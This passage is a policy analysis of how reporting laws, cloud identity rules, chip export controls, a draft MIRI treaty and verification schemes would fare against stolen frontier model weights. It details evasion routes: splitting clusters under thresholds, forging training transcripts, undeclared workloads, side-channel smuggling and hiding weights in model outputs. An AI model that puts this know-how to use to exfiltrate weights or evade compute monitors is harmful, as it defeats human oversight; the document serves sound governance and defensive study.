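Defenders of the thresholds can reply that legislators meant them for lawful developers, not for catching spies, and the texts support this. SB 53's findings note that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some report too little or inconsistently. The law is meant to make that reporting standard and compulsory. The European Commission says it uses training compute partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily, which is a good reason only if providers cooperate. Theft of trade secrets and computer intrusion are already crimes, and a reporting requirement will not deter someone who is willing to commit them.

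There is also a practical argument for basing the definition on training. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to keep them in step with technical change. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A definition based on training does fairly well by both standards, but one based on possession would do badly because outsiders can't see who holds a copy of a file.

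This reply seems right about the foreign agency. A duty to notify would not make the agency do so, and its absence from the register is not a flaw in the register as long as nobody treats it as a list of everyone with a frontier model. The reply is weaker for the victim of the theft and for a lawful company buying access to a model, since these laws were written to regulate businesses of that kind. The victim could report the theft before anyone is injured, as New York's earlier text would often have required, and the buyer could ask its supplier to show where the model came from.

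## Rules that make cloud providers identify AI customers

A thief without a data centre can rent space in one. The company that rents out the chips took no part in the theft, wants to keep its licence to do business, and knows who pays the bill, so it may tell officials things that a thief would not. The American government has tried to make use of this mainly through a January 2024 proposal on the customers of American cloud providers and an export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, on data centres abroad.

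### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, made the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined the demands of two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can identify them. The second, Executive Order 14110, added the training of large AI models.

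Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of anyone who controlled such a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have had to keep records of these checks for two years after the account closed or was last used. The rules would have covered free trials too. American providers would have had to demand the same checks from foreign resellers and drop any that did not carry them out.

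These identity checks applied regardless of what the customer did with the machines, but a separate duty to report depended on that use. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* quotes the rule as requiring a provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training" of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The duty applied only if the provider knew of the transaction, but knowledge included awareness that one was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately looking away. The report would have included the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run.

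The bureau's examples of malicious uses included finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering and disinformation. It left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, providers would have had to work out for themselves whether a customer might be training a covered model.

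The bureau defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" through computing power, and set no minimum amount of computation. Any fine-tuning of a stolen frontier model would therefore have been reportable if the model met the Secretary's conditions. This is much stricter than the European test of a third of the original training compute. Running the model unchanged would not have been reportable.

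The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect reports on training. He left in place the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in 2021 at the end of his first term.

### The November 2026 rule

For years, American export law covered sending a chip abroad but not letting a foreign customer use one remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in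 another country.

A notice of 15 January in the Federal Register (2026) dealt with a narrower case. It made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule goes much further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official texts.)

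Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence at that point, and a data centre that already had them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau decides applications case by case.

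The licence requirement covers inference as well as training, although the rule's summary describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The requirement depends on the amount of computing power supplied, and the bureau says it chose a level sufficient for "training or running" such models. The bureau exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. This gives a customer that wants to hide its work a reason to call it a recommender system.

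Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the definition of "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

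Nvidia's newer GB200 chips are about two and a half times as fast, so roughly 300 of them reach the same total.

This limit restricts training severely. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about five months to train DeepSeek's V3. The limit restricts someone who already has a model less. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's own service, the same chips could run about 12,000 agents at once on a model of V3's size if each request carried 25,000 tokens, and about 40,000 if the agents used the model as people do in a chat.

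Inference is also easier to divide than training, since two copies of a finished model never need to communicate. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data as a unified whole. A customer could apparently stay below the threshold by renting 500 H100s from each of four unconnected companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

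The rule also formally repeals most of the AI diffusion rule, including the entry that put model weights on the export-control list. So the bureau now controls the rental of large numbers of chips to Chinese companies, but no longer controls the export of closed frontier models' weights.

Separately, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would put remote access into the export-control statute itself, whereas the November rule relies on powers the bureau already had. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as an important step in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is in force, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

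### A tenant with 300 chips

Suppose a company rents 300 H100s for six months, uploads a stolen model the size of V3 and runs it. The GPUs could support nearly 5,000 agents with requests of 25,000 tokens. This is a serious operation, but a cloud provider would see it as a good medium-sized account. The table assumes the tenant is a foreign company with a Chinese parent.

| What the tenant does | 2024 proposal, at an American provider | November 2026 rule, at a data centre abroad |
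|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on 300 H100s | Provider verifies identity and reports nothing | 4.7 million TPP, below the threshold |
| Also fine-tunes it | Reportable, if the provider knows and the model is covered | No difference |
| Runs it on 300 GB200s | Provider verifies identity and reports nothing | About 12 million TPP, at the threshold |
| Runs it on 1,000 H100s | Provider verifies identity and reports nothing | Data centre needs a licence |

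The figures for the November rule are based on the tenant being the data centre's only Chinese customer. The bureau refers to supplying "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another, so there is some doubt about whether a data centre should add its Chinese customers together. If it should, 300 H100s could put a data centre with other Chinese customers over the threshold.

The November rule does not cover Brazilian-owned or British-owned tenants as customers, however many chips they rent. It also does not seem to cover a Chinese-owned tenant in Virginia, because the licence is for sending chips abroad or transferring them within a foreign country. The 2024 proposal would have covered the tenant in Virginia, but not a customer who signed up with an American provider's foreign subsidiary, because the bureau excluded those subsidiaries.

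Even when the November rule requires a licence, the application concerns the customer's ownership and the number of chips, so a Chinese company running a stolen model needs the same licence as one running its own.

### What the provider can see

The provider has the tenant's account details and knows how the tenant pays. Because it charges for the chips, it also knows exactly how many the tenant rents, where they are and how long the tenant has them. It can measure power use, and could probably tell from such readings that the chips are doing inference.

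A cloud provider can learn little from the volume of a tenant's traffic. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so even if all 300 chips generate text at the average rate of DeepSeek's fleet, their output comes to around ten megabits per second, about as much as two high-definition film streams. The model upload is larger, at about 700 gigabytes, but customers move files of that size every day, many of them open-weight models. The addresses the tenant connects to might be more revealing, particularly if its agents are attacking other companies.

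The provider sees much less of the software. Under the bureau's definition of these cloud services, the customer chooses the operating system, storage and programs, while the provider usually looks after the hardware. If the service is managed, the provider also handles part of the configuration and may learn which programs are running. A provider that rents out whole "bare-metal" machines has little reason to inspect what runs on them.

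Contracts and privacy law restrict which customer data a cloud provider may read, and encryption can make that data unreadable to the provider. A customer can encrypt its stored files with a key that the provider doesn't hold. The model has to be decrypted before the chips can use it, but recent Nvidia chips offer a "confidential computing" mode that is meant to shut out even the provider's administrators while the model runs. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want these protections, and AI developers rely on them to keep their weights from being stolen from rented machines. A rule that weakened the protections to help providers find stolen models would also make models easier to steal.

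Even if the provider could read everything, it would find a very large file of numbers with nothing in it to prove who had trained the model. The provider would need something from the victim to compare the file with. The victim could circulate a digital fingerprint of the exact file, but the fingerprint would no longer match if the thief rounded the weights to fewer bits. A comparison that survived such changes would need details of the model itself, which the victim may hesitate to send to every cloud company after a theft. Comparing the model's answers with the original's would be easier, but a customer running the model privately would not let outsiders query it.

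### Extending identification to inference

The case for extending identification rules beyond training is that someone who steals a model may only run it. A thief without a data centre would have to rent chips, and the cloud provider's records may be the only link between those chips and a real person. The November rule already reflects the view that running a model can matter as much as training one.

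Identity records would be most useful to investigators who already have a lead. If a victim traces its files to a rented server, or finds attacks coming from one, investigators need to find out who rented it. The 2021 order had this purpose, and in 2024 the bureau cited stolen intellectual property as one of the harms. The records would also cover the server the thief first copied the weights to, which may belong to a different provider from the one that runs the model.

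Cost looks like the weakest objection. The bureau estimated that verifying a new account would take about twenty minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. Its estimate of the 2024 proposal's total cost ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, mostly because it didn't know how many firms resell cloud services. The low figure assumes 20 firms with 100 new accounts each. The high figure assumes 1,837 firms with 1,000 each, or 1.8 million checks a year, and counts every telecommunications reseller in the country. Licensing costs far more than identification when it stops a sale. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

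Privacy is a more serious concern. A provider has to collect details from all its customers, Americans included, to find out which are foreign, and then protect those details from the same hackers. The firms that commented before the 2024 proposal raised concerns about European and Californian privacy law, and the bureau dropped the idea of requiring national identification numbers as unduly burdensome. Reporting every inference customer to the government would intrude further on privacy, since it would give officials a register of who uses AI and how much.

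A threshold would shorten that register, but a good level is hard to find. One copy of a model like V3 runs on 16 chips, and a threshold that low would cover university groups, start-ups and any company that runs an open-weight model on rented machines. A threshold of 760 H100s would exclude most of these customers, but also the tenant with 300. Officials still couldn't tell a thief from the remaining lawful customers, because a provider can't report whose weights a customer is running.

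Some firms that submitted early comments doubted that identification would work at all, because malicious actors know how to get around it. A shell company with a clean director and a real bank account would pass most checks. But forming one takes time and leaves records, and a criminal group may make mistakes that an intelligence agency would not. The agency probably won't rent chips anyway, because it can put 16 or 300 of them in a building it owns, where no cloud provider would have a record of their use.

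For these reasons, the identity checks from 2024 seem worthwhile for inference as well as training, but routine reports on inference customers do not. A provider can verify an account cheaply and keep the file until an investigator with a lead asks for it. But if the victim never discovers the theft, nobody will know which file to request.

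## A draft treaty that caps training

Reporting laws and cloud rules let developers train models of any size, but a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs everywhere and put most of the world's AI chips under inspection. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the ban because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it. If watching for training could ever work against stolen weights, it should work under this treaty, because inspectors would be on site with the chips.

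### What the draft would ban

The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a hundredth of the size at which California's law starts to cover a model, and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

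The rule on chips covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. States would have 120 days to find every such cluster and move it into a declared facility, where the owners could keep using their chips remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the facility.

Because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability needs, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The drafters think this is manageable because they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total.

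Enforcement starts with sanctions and can end with cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. If the treaty's Executive Council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself.

### Accounting for chip-hours

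Inspectors at a declared facility need a way to tell that nobody is training a forbidden model there. One method is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart described a year before the draft. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and inspectors check the entries. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so to rule out such a run, the operator must account for more than 90% of those chip-hours. A cheating operator could spread the run over a year, and the unexplained share would then have to stay below 1%.

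Inspectors can check an entry by repeating part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. This requires the operator's code and weights, which governments may regard as some of their most sensitive secrets. Inspectors can also rule out training without learning what the chips did, for instance by showing that their connections were too slow for it. Scher and Thiergart see a difficulty with the first kind of check, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP may therefore use 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors had to take it on trust that a third of the operations at the 10,000-chip site were overhead, the operator could hide up to 2.4 million chip-hours a month, enough for three forbidden runs.

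A stolen model running at a declared site would pass this test, because its chip-hours go to inference, which the treaty permits. Banning unlisted models would not make the accounting much more useful. One copy on 16 chips uses 11,520 chip-hours a month, or 0.16% of the site's total, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the site's chip-hours to rule it out. Checking which model is running would work better.

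### Connections too slow for training

Developers usually train a large model by giving groups of chips different portions of the data. After each step, the groups combine their results into a correction for every weight. Groups that run a finished model for different users don't exchange corrections; they only receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference by arranging chips in "pods" of 128, with fast connections within each pod and very slow ones to everything else.

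They base their figures on Llama 3.1 405B. One correction for that model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a training step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second. A pod doing inference reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, or 1.5 million times less.

Research on distributed training has narrowed the gap. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that a cheat could shrink the corrections a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often, which brings the requirement down to 13.1 megabytes per second. They want to make even that run about a hundred times slower:

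13.1 megabytes per second ÷ 100 ≈ 131 kilobytes per second ≈ 1 megabit per second

The limited connection could still carry the text, though images and video might not fit. Inspectors could check the networking equipment with cameras and visits, without reading any code. Article VII of the draft treaty would allow the inspectorate to impose limits of this kind. Loading the Llama model at the limited speed would take 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that restores full speed from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours.

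None of this hinders someone running a stolen model. A pod of 128 H100s has 10,240 gigabytes of memory, enough for 15 copies of V3. Scher and Thiergart mention that smaller pods could block inference on especially large models. Four H100s, for example, have 320 gigabytes, slightly too little for V3 even at half a byte per weight. But pods that small would also stop everyone who runs such a model lawfully.

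The slow connection might do more to prevent the theft itself. At 1 megabit per second, V3's 671 gigabytes would take 62 days to leave a pod. Scher and Thiergart compare their limit to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's proposal to cap uploads from data centres to prevent such theft. They also cite early work suggesting that a thief could compress the weights to about one bit each, which would cut the time to eight days. Once the switch is open, the full file could leave in 13 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. A thief might also find another copy outside the pod, in the site's ordinary storage.

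### What 16 chips can do

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s needs no inspector. At 40% utilisation, a forbidden training run on it would take:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

The drafters arrive at two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

| Limit in the draft | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation | Time on the drafters' assumptions |
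|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: inspectors must approve the run | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on training | 5 years | 2 years |

The small-cluster limit works against training a large model from scratch, but it is much weaker against someone who already has a model and wants to change it. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, or roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to need approval. Counting only the computation, 16 chips could do that much in 13 days. But they would run short of memory, because adjusting every weight means storing the corrections and other working data alongside the model. A thief would probably have to train a small set of added weights instead, which may be enough to remove refusals. Teaching a model to reason at length can take far more computation.

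Running the model is even easier. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and V3's weights take up 671 at one byte each. The rest can hold the text the model is working on.

Sixteen chips can hold the model, but they limit how much work it can do. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's own service, they would generate about 17,000 tokens per second. That could support about 850 agents if they used the model as people do in a chat, 250 if their requests were 25,000 tokens long, and about 20 at 128,000 tokens. The real numbers would be lower, because DeepSeek gets its efficiency by spreading the model over many more chips. A few dozen agents that write code or look for software vulnerabilities all day would be valuable to an intelligence agency or a criminal group. A public service would need far more capacity, as would the huge fleets of AI researchers that might speed up AI development.

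A larger model might not fit within the limit. One ten times the size of V3 would take up about 3,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, which is the memory of 42 H100s. The thief would have to break the limit or accept very slow answers. Because the leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, outsiders can't say how many of their models are too large to fit within it.

A thief who wants more agents could set up more sites. Since the copies can run separately, 100 sites of 16 chips each could together do almost as much as DeepSeek's public service did in early 2025. The draft tries to prevent this by barring states from splitting up clusters to avoid the rule, and by including chips "networked to perform workloads together" in its definition of a cluster. Chips at different sites might meet that definition if their agents exchange messages while working on a shared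 project, but inspectors would first have to find the sites.

The drafters expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may become "quite difficult". Article V gives states 120 days to find them all, but in an appendix the drafters expect clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about ten months at 40% utilisation, which gives an honest state time to find it. The same cluster would be useful on its first day if it ran stolen weights, because it would not need to train a model.

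### No article on theft

The draft lets people keep using models that exist when it takes effect. By the drafters' count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so the drafters considered it infeasible to stop people from running them. They chose to prevent large modifications instead.

That reasoning suits open-weight models, but the rule applies equally to public and secret models, and to developers and thieves. If a state stole a rival's best model and ran it in a declared facility for its own analysts, it would have trained nothing, its chips would be under inspection, and inference is allowed. It would seem to break no article unless it used the model for forbidden research or the model counted as superintelligent, which the draft defines as able to plan and carry out the destruction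 of humanity. Few states would admit to having stolen a model that met that definition.

No article requires developers or governments to secure weights. The closest is Article XIII, which doesn't give states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But it covers the treaty's own tests of newly trained models and was probably not meant to address theft. An appendix on what governments can do now recommends better security for AI projects, to keep models from terrorists and rogue states.

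Other provisions could make theft easier. The treaty's technical body may request the finished model from any run that needs approval, so it would build up a collection worth stealing. The draft requires that body to follow "robust security practices" but doesn't define them. It also lists cyber intelligence as a lawful means of verification, and forbids states to interfere with such means or hide from them. A hacker who breaks into a data centre to look for illegal training is well placed to copy the weights. The draft is surely not meant to outlaw ordinary security, but it doesn't specify which security measures would count as interference or hiding.

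The treaty would also give states more reason to steal. A country without a frontier model could no longer train one lawfully, and a stolen copy would keep its value longer because nobody else could train a successor. But weights might be easier to guard once large clusters are in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart suggest that joint monitoring of traffic in and out of data centres could reduce the risk of someone moving weights improperly.

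The drafters could fairly reply that they want to prevent superintelligence and care little who holds today's models. On that view, the theft of a model that can't bring superintelligence closer is a problem for its owner but not for the treaty. Whether that reply works depends on what existing models can do.

### When inference becomes dangerous

The drafters accept this condition. They want to stop before anyone has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when run or substantially automate AI development, because afterwards "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". Their framework concentrates on training, and they say controlling inference would take more invasive measures.

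In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not seem clearly capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference. That judgement is now hard to defend. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a significant and rising part of the research at leading developers, though mostly under human direction. Whether this counts as substantial automation is debatable, and whether any current model could cause a catastrophe is even less clear. But a treaty that took effect now would have to treat the best existing models as possible tools for the research it forbids. The conference version of the agreement, published in July 2026, still describes the proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today", with a warning that advances in AI could weaken it.

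Stolen copies would be the hardest to control. The research ban relies on few people having the necessary skills, and an inspector can't interview agents running on a hidden cluster. The cluster limit would slow the agents down, because they would need chips to test their ideas and 16 chips don't allow many experiments, but it wouldn't stop them from designing better algorithms for someone with more hardware.

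Scher and Thiergart had already described a way to monitor inference, in which a filter that both sides trust would scan all of a model's inputs and outputs and flag forbidden uses. The filter would probably cost less than a tenth as much as running the model. It works only if every copy is behind it, so they list strong weight security among the measures that need an early start, saying it may be "the only chance to monitor inference". Scher co-wrote both documents, so the treaty's lack of an article on weight security is unlikely to be an oversight. The omission fits a plan to stop before inference matters, but makes less sense if inference already matters.

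The United States and China are nowhere near such a treaty. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump rejected guardrails in public. At a White House summit that day, President Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The leaders still agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Analysts cited in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that the two countries share the risk from AI, but that competition between them looms.

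MIRI's drafters imagine six stages on the way to safe superintelligence. Secure channels between officials would come in the second stage, and the limits on training and chips would take effect only in the fourth. Every model trained before then would count as an existing model, and its holders could keep running it.

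## Verification by declared models and checked workloads

Inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would look for forbidden training. Other designs would make operators declare which model their chips are running and give inspectors ways to check the declaration. A thief whose chips were covered by such a scheme would have to account for the stolen model.

### Weights without a history

Shavit's 2023 proposal is the earliest of the designs discussed here. Firmware in each AI chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, in his example about once every ten days, and copy whatever part of a model was in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would change if the copy were altered. For every training run, the owner would also keep a "training transcript" containing the settings, the training data in order, and weights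 saved along the way. Governments would track chips from the factory and maintain a directory of owners, so that inspectors could pick chips at random without worrying about secret stockpiles.

For each hash of model weights that inspectors find, the owner must supply the transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors then re-run a few short stretches of training, from one saved version to the next, and check that they get roughly the same result. They do this on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so they can test the model without taking it away.

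A thief would have trouble meeting this demand, because the stolen file contains the final weights but no record of the training. Shavit builds on Proof-of-Learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed to let developers prove that a model is theirs. It should defeat someone who has the final weights and even the training data, but doesn't know the order in which the developer used the data. Other researchers have since forged transcripts that pass the original test, and Shavit concedes that nobody has a provably secure version. Still, he worries most about a cheat who has done the training and wants to alter the true transcript, and a thief has much less to work with.

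The thief could instead present the stolen weights as the starting point of a new training run. Shavit would block this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed. The thief would do better to steal the transcript too, but it includes saved versions of the model, and each saved version of a large model may take up terabytes.

Innocent users of published models couldn't meet the same demand either. A company that runs DeepSeek's V3 has the weights but no transcript, so inspectors would need a list of published models to exempt.

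All this assumes that the stolen model runs on monitored chips, but a thief would use exempt ones. Shavit accepts that owners would have to leave some chips out of the scheme, because inspectors can't reliably distinguish training from climate modeling and other heavy computing. He wrote his rules for training, but in a footnote he calls inference an easy case to add, since firmware could copy the weights of a running model in the same way.

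Even then, inspectors would have to pick the right chips. For a 90% chance of catching an activity that lasts a year, Shavit's formula comes to roughly:

chips to inspect in the year ≈ 2.3 ÷ (share of chips involved × 0.95)

The 2.3 comes from the 90% target, and 0.95 is the chance that a chip has saved a copy within a 30-day inspection period. A year-long training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 320 H100s at full speed. If the owner has 10,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 76 of them to catch the run. If a stolen model were running on 16 of those 10,000 chips, they would need to examine about 1,500 to catch it.

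### Four claims to check

The 2025 design by Baker and colleagues covers large-scale inference from the start. Operators would declare their models, training data, usage data and code, using technology that keeps the contents secret. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims, which the authors call subgoals:

- The operator did the work it declared, and the declared models produced the declared outputs.
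- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- The declared data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

A cheat will attack whichever claim inspectors check least well, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent ways to check each claim. They group these into six layers, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims on its own. One layer uses security functions inside the chips, another puts taps on the cables between machines, and a third measures power draw and other physical signs from outside. States could start fairly soon on the other three, which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Cheats will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

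As in Shavit's scheme, inspectors would re-run random samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, but here the samples would include batches of a chatbot's answers as well as stretches of training. An operator might prepare data or code that produces a match without doing the declared work, so inspectors would need further tests for such tricks. The operator would control what leaves the cluster, ideally only a verdict on compliance.

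Baker and colleagues limit the design to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and suggest that it may be practical to raise that threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips.

### A stolen model in three places

Suppose a company serves a stolen model to the public from a declared data centre and tells inspectors that the model is an open-weight one. The inspectors load the published weights, re-run a sample of the answers and get different text. The company would do better to hand over the stolen weights and call them its own new model. The re-run then reproduces the answers, because the declared model produced them. The model also passes any safety test that the victim's original would pass.

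The company still has to explain where the model came from. If inspectors require a training record, the company has to invent a run on chips that were under inspection at the time. Baker and colleagues also list financial audits as a supplementary check, and a frontier run should appear in the accounts as spending of tens of millions of dollars or more. But if the company claims the run took place before inspections began, inspectors may have little to check the claim against.

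The company could also run the stolen model in the declared data centre without declaring it. Inspectors would then rely on compute accounting. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to leave significant uncertainty, so the accounts might reveal a public service running on 3,000 of a site's 10,000 chips but not a copy running on 16. Cable taps could do better if they picked up traffic that no declared job explains, though the most thorough kind would need new networking hardware next to the chips.

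Hidden sites are the hardest case. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction and inspecting suspicious buildings, but their scheme might exempt people who own only a few chips, and a thief may need no more than that.

### Records that the operator can't change later

A newer design gives inspectors a better chance of detecting small undeclared workloads at declared sites. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya at MIRI, describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. The target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the whole system.

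Taps on the network connections of each group of a few hundred chips would calculate hashes of everything that passes in or out. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers on the site. At least three separate machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would re-run the work and have to agree before any result is released. The operator couldn't pass off altered records as the originals, because they would no longer match the hashes.

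Cankaya suggests that such a system could enforce a whitelist, among other rules, so that nobody could deploy a model, even inside the company, before it was approved. A sampled answer from an unapproved model would then be a violation in itself.

The number of samples needed depends on how common the violation is, regardless of the size of the site. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules, the chance of finding at least one in *n* samples is:

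1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a stolen copy running on 16 of 10,000 chips produces 0.16% of the records, checking 1,000 sampled records would give an 80% chance of finding it. Checking 3,000 would raise that to 99%, and either sample would be much more effective than monitoring power use.

The calculation holds only if the copy's text goes through a tap. An operator might smuggle text out by radio signals or along the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to limit such channels to less than a few kilobits per second than to close them completely. At the 17 bits per token that Scher and Thiergart use, one kilobit per second would carry about 60 tokens per second, as much as three busy agents write. Agents that reported only their conclusions would need less bandwidth.

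The verifier could optionally fill a machine's memory with random data and then query the contents. If the machine returns the correct data quickly, it has no room left for a hidden model. Clearing a group's working memory this way would take tens of minutes, and clearing its built-in drives would take hours.

### Getting the same answer twice

All of these checks rely on a re-run to show whether the declared model wrote a text. But the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a Qwen model produced 80 different texts, even with random choice switched off. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the total, and that order can change with the number of requests a chip handles at once.

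Karvonen and colleagues tolerate the small differences and look for larger ones. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. If the operator and the inspector start from the same random seed, they should get nearly the same tokens, and in the experiments over 98% matched. A trusted copy of the model processes the finished text in one pass, without generating it again, and calculates how much higher it scored a different token at each mismatch. Over enough tokens, the average score shows whether the operator used the declared model and settings.

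The hardest test was to detect a slight change in how randomly Qwen3-30B chose its tokens when the operators used several types of chip. A different model under a false name should be much easier to detect, since the method can distinguish a model from a copy of itself that uses coarser rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the tolerance. Most of the supposed randomness is predictable if the inspector knows the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only that last number changes during normal service, so the operator has to log one extra integer for each pass through the model. An emulator on ordinary processors then reproduces the chip's rounding exactly. The exception was some code for compressed models, which adds numbers in an unpredictable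 order. Emulation is also slow. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000 times, so an inspector without chips of the same kind can practically check only tiny samples.

Replay can also help the victim. A thief inside a developer's network might hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, using the small differences that nobody can explain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tests a server that replays answers and flags suspicious ones. For Qwen3-30B, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden information, with false alarms on 0.01% of the tests. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method does not protect against a thief who copies the file by another route.

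### Proofs made during training

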